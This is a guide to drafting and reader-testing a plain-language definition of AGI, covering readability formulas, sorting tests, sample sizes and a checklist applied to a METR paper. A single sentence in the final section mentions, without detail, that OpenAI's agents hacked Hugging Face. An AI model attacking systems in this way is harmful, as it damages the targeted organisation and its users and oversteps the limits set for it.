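> Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all mental tasks at least as well as people who have practice at them. These tasks include projects that take months. A chess program is not AGI because it does only one thing. AGI would not need a body or feelings. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by paid work. As of 5 December 2026, experts disagree on whether AGI exists. OpenAI's president has said he thinks its model GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI, but public tests leave out too many tasks to confirm that.

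In *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts* (2024), people read 900 definitions of specialist concepts and explained what made them hard to understand. Their complaints included too much detail, complicated writing and the lack of an example or analogy. The 12 words about the chess program are therefore worth keeping, while the cost of running the system, the tools it may use and the exact share of tasks can go on a full page. The outline below includes draft text for most of its parts.

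| Part of the page | Draft text or contents |
|---|---|
| Definition | The first two sentences of the 100-word version |
| What it leaves open | "We have not set an exact share for 'nearly all', a limit on cost or a list of tools the AI may use." |
| Two other definitions | "OpenAI's charter (2018) requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, which runs AI tests, requires AI that can learn any skill people can, as efficiently as they do." |
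| What would qualify | "An AI that could run a building project, prepare a company's accounts, plan a school's timetable and do nearly all other mental tasks as well as people who do them regularly." |
| What does not | "A program that beats every chess champion but cannot write a letter." |
| Does AGI exist? | The second paragraph of the 100-word version, with the date of the last check |
| Why it matters for policy | "A US law from December 2025 tells a Pentagon committee to plan for AGI but does not define it. The committee could prepare for very different machines depending on the definition it chooses." |
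| Sources | Links to the charter, the law and the test results, with the date of each version |
| Who wrote and paid for it | Names, employers, funders and any financial interest in AI companies |

The AGI definitions from OpenAI's charter and ARC Prize make a useful pair because a system could meet one and fail the other. An AI that had mastered most paid work after years of training, but took 10,000 attempts to learn a new card game, would be AGI only under the charter's definition.

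The row on policy has to show that wording has consequences. In their handbook, Adams and colleagues assume that no single definition of AI is correct and warn that changing a few words can alter what a law covers. The handbook is also a good model for the last row because its opening pages name the editors, the contributing authors and the two organisations that paid for it, Fathom and the Siegel Family Endowment.

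### What readability formulas miss

Many word processors can score how hard a text is to read. One of the most common formulas, Flesch–Kincaid, gives the result as an American school grade:

Grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A writer who trusted the Flesch-Kincaid readability formula would choose the worse of these two definitions. "AGI is AI that can think like a human" has nine words and 13 syllables, which puts it at about grade 5. "AGI is AI that can do nearly all mental tasks, even months-long projects, at least as well as people with practice" has 21 words and 31 syllables, which puts it at about grade 10. On the scale in *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, grade 5 is easy and grade 10 is difficult.

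The score depends only on length, so it can't show whether readers know the words. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019) gives the example of "I wave my hand" and "I waive my rights", which get the same score from most formulas. Ginny Redish, who co-wrote the article, helped revise a lease for tenants who struggled with reading, and replaced "security deposit" with "promise money". The new phrase scored better on all the formulas. The tenants had never heard of it and became agitated, but once they sounded out "security deposit", they knew exactly what it was. Similarly, replacing "AGI" with "all-round AI" would improve a page's score but hide the term people were looking for.

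Rewriting a text to get a better score may not help readers either. UXmatters describes an experiment in which Tom Duffy and Paula Kabance tested an original text against versions with shorter sentences, simpler words or both. The grade fell by up to six levels, but comprehension did not improve. Leslie Olsen and Rod Johnson later found that the changes had removed the connections between ideas. A writer could easily do the same to an explainer by cutting "because" from the sentence about the chess program. Richard Kern had reached a similar conclusion in 1980, according to Our Languages' *Readability formulas, programs and tools*, a Canadian government blog post.

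A bad readability score can still be a useful warning. AHRQ suggests circling the long words and sentences, then asking whether the intended readers are likely to understand them.

### Testing the page on readers

The cheapest test is to ask a few people to explain the text in their own words. *Paraphrase Testing*, another piece of US government advice, recommends six to nine participants and no yes-or-no questions. People may answer yes to "Was that clear?" just to be polite, so it is better to ask them what AGI means. It also helps to ask what might confuse other people, since some participants would rather talk about others' difficulties than admit their own.

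Even a small test can reveal a serious mistake. *Usability testing* describes how the US National Cancer Institute tested a brochure called "People of Color Get Skin Cancer, Too". People understood the information inside, but the title made them think the brochure was only for African Americans. The team changed the title to "Anyone Can Get ..." and tested again, and this time everyone said the information was for them too. *Test your assumptions* recommends at least two rounds of testing for this reason. It also warns that focus groups are better for learning about people's attitudes than for checking whether they understand a text.

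A larger test can measure how many readers understood the definition. Each reader sees one version of the page, then sorts six imaginary systems into "AGI", "not AGI" and "cannot tell". The answers below follow from the 100-word version.

| System | Right answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats every chess champion but can do nothing else | Not AGI | Thinking that one superhuman skill is enough |
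| A chatbot answers questions on any subject well but fails at every project longer than a day | Not AGI | Ignoring long projects |
| Software with no body or feelings does nearly all mental tasks, including year-long projects, as well as people with practice | AGI | Expecting a robot or a conscious machine |
| A system does the same tasks better than most people with practice, but not as well as the world's best experts | AGI | Taking "people" to mean top experts |
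| A company announces that its new model is AGI but publishes only its mathematics scores | Cannot tell | Treating an announcement as proof |
| A household robot cooks, chats and seems to have feelings, but nobody has tested it on anything else | Cannot tell | Judging by a humanlike manner |

Each of the three answers is right for two of the six systems, so a reader who gives the same answer every time gets two right. Someone who guesses at random will also get two right on average, and has a 1 in 729 chance of getting all six. The systems should appear in random order. Another group should sort them without reading any definition, because many people may already know that a chess program isn't AGI.

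Suppose 50 people take the test and half of them sort the household robot correctly. The usual margin of error for a result like this is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of readers, or 14 percentage points, so the true share among similar readers is probably between 36% and 64%. With 200 readers, the margin falls to about 7 points. A test with 50 readers is large enough to find a serious fault but too small to show that a minor edit helped.

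When 200 randomly assigned readers see each version, each result has a margin of error of 7 points, and the difference between the two has a margin of about 10 (√(7² + 7²)). If 62% sort a system correctly after reading one version and 55% after reading the other, the difference could easily be chance. The test would miss even a true difference of 10 points about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 400 readers per version. *Comparative studies*, from the US guide, uses 700 per version as its example, which gives a margin of about 5 points on the difference.

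The same guide advises choosing the measure of success before the test. Here it could be the average number of systems readers sort correctly. A writer who checks all six systems separately and reports only the biggest improvement will often be reporting a chance result. The comparison also doesn't show why one version did better, so the paraphrase interviews should come first.

The test is cheap. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey of 200 American adults, who earned $12 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute test costs $1 per reader, or $400 for two groups of 200, plus the recruitment website's fees. However, the margins of error account only for chance, and people who take online surveys are probably more used to computers than most. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults don't use chatbots at all, so the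 writer should make sure enough non-users take part.

Careless participants are a problem too. Hou and colleagues collected 900 responses and excluded 85 because those participants got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right. That rule made sense in a study of opinions, but in a test of understanding it would remove readers the page had confused. A safer way to identify careless participants is to include a question unrelated to the definition, such as "Choose the third answer".

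Another option is the "cloze" test, in which readers fill in words removed from the text. *Looking at the different ways to test content* (2016), by the former US government digital team 18F, recommends it for technical subjects. But someone could correctly complete "at least as well as people with ___" from grammar or memory and still think a chess program is AGI.

### What published studies suggest

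Krafft and colleagues also asked people to classify six technologies, but their 98 participants were AI researchers, who judged whether each technology relied on AI without seeing a definition. Of these researchers, 93% classified the voice assistant Siri as AI, and none classified binoculars that way. They were divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% classified as AI. Since specialists disagreed about the Roomba, a test for the public should use only systems that the definition clearly includes or excludes. Including binoculars is also a good idea, because anyone who calls them AI probably isn't paying attention.

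*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) found that three in ten US adults correctly identified all six uses of AI in a Pew survey. Public awareness may be better than this figure suggests. If people had an 82% chance of getting each item right, and their answers were independent, only about 30% would get all six. Anyone who reports the sorting test should therefore give the average score as well as the share of perfect scores.

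*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) comes closest to testing a definition in use. The researchers gave 78 employees of a large industrial company a web tool for working out how the EU's AI Act classified their own AI projects. They watched 11 of the employees, who often struggled to decide whether their project met the act's definition of an "AI system". The other 67 worked alone and opened definitions and examples more than any other help. Only 9% of them clicked for an expert's contact details, although having an expert available got the highest rating in the questionnaire afterwards. People's opinions of a page can be a poor guide to what they use, which is a good reason to test the page by having readers sort systems rather than rate its clarity.

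Some of the observed employees also gave wrong answers because they imagined how someone might misuse their system, when the question was about its intended purpose. Readers in a sorting test could make a similar mistake by judging a future version of a system, so the descriptions should state what the system can do now.

### A checklist, with METR's paper as the example

These ten questions apply to any explainer. METR's paper is a fair test because it is careful and comes from specialists.

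| Question | METR's paper |
|---|---|
| Does it say what range of tasks AGI covers? | Yes: "the vast majority of cognitive tasks" |
| Does it say which people the AI has to match? | Partly. The opening says only "human-level", but the working definition says "expert" |
| Does it avoid implying that AGI must be conscious? | Yes. It defines AGI by what it can do |
| Is the status statement separate and dated? | No. "Hypothetical" is part of the definition, and the paper has no date |
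| Does it give rival definitions and say who holds them? | Yes, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's |
| Does it keep to one meaning? | Partly. It switches to a stricter one after the first page, but announces the change |
| Does it give an example that qualifies and one that doesn't? | No |
| Is the wording plain? | No. The opening sentence has 31 words, and "multimodal models" comes without an explanation |
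| Can readers check the claims? | Yes. It has 31 notes |
| Does it say who wrote and paid for it? | No. It names no author or funder |

METR gets four clear passes, but which questions it fails matters more than the total. The missing funder is easy to add. The change of meaning is more serious because it affects which kind of AI the paper's warnings are about. The lack of examples also causes confusion. METR calls AGI hypothetical, then reports that Google DeepMind's researchers classify ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", which could reasonably leave a reader unsure whether AGI already exists.

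The missing date is most misleading in the section on hacking. METR writes that current language models can't reliably solve professional-level cyber challenges, citing a Google document from May 2025. A reader in December 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, could think this describes the latest models.

METR could fix the most serious problem by opening with the definition the rest of the paper uses: "In this paper, AGI means AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months." This sentence has 23 words, fewer than the current opening.
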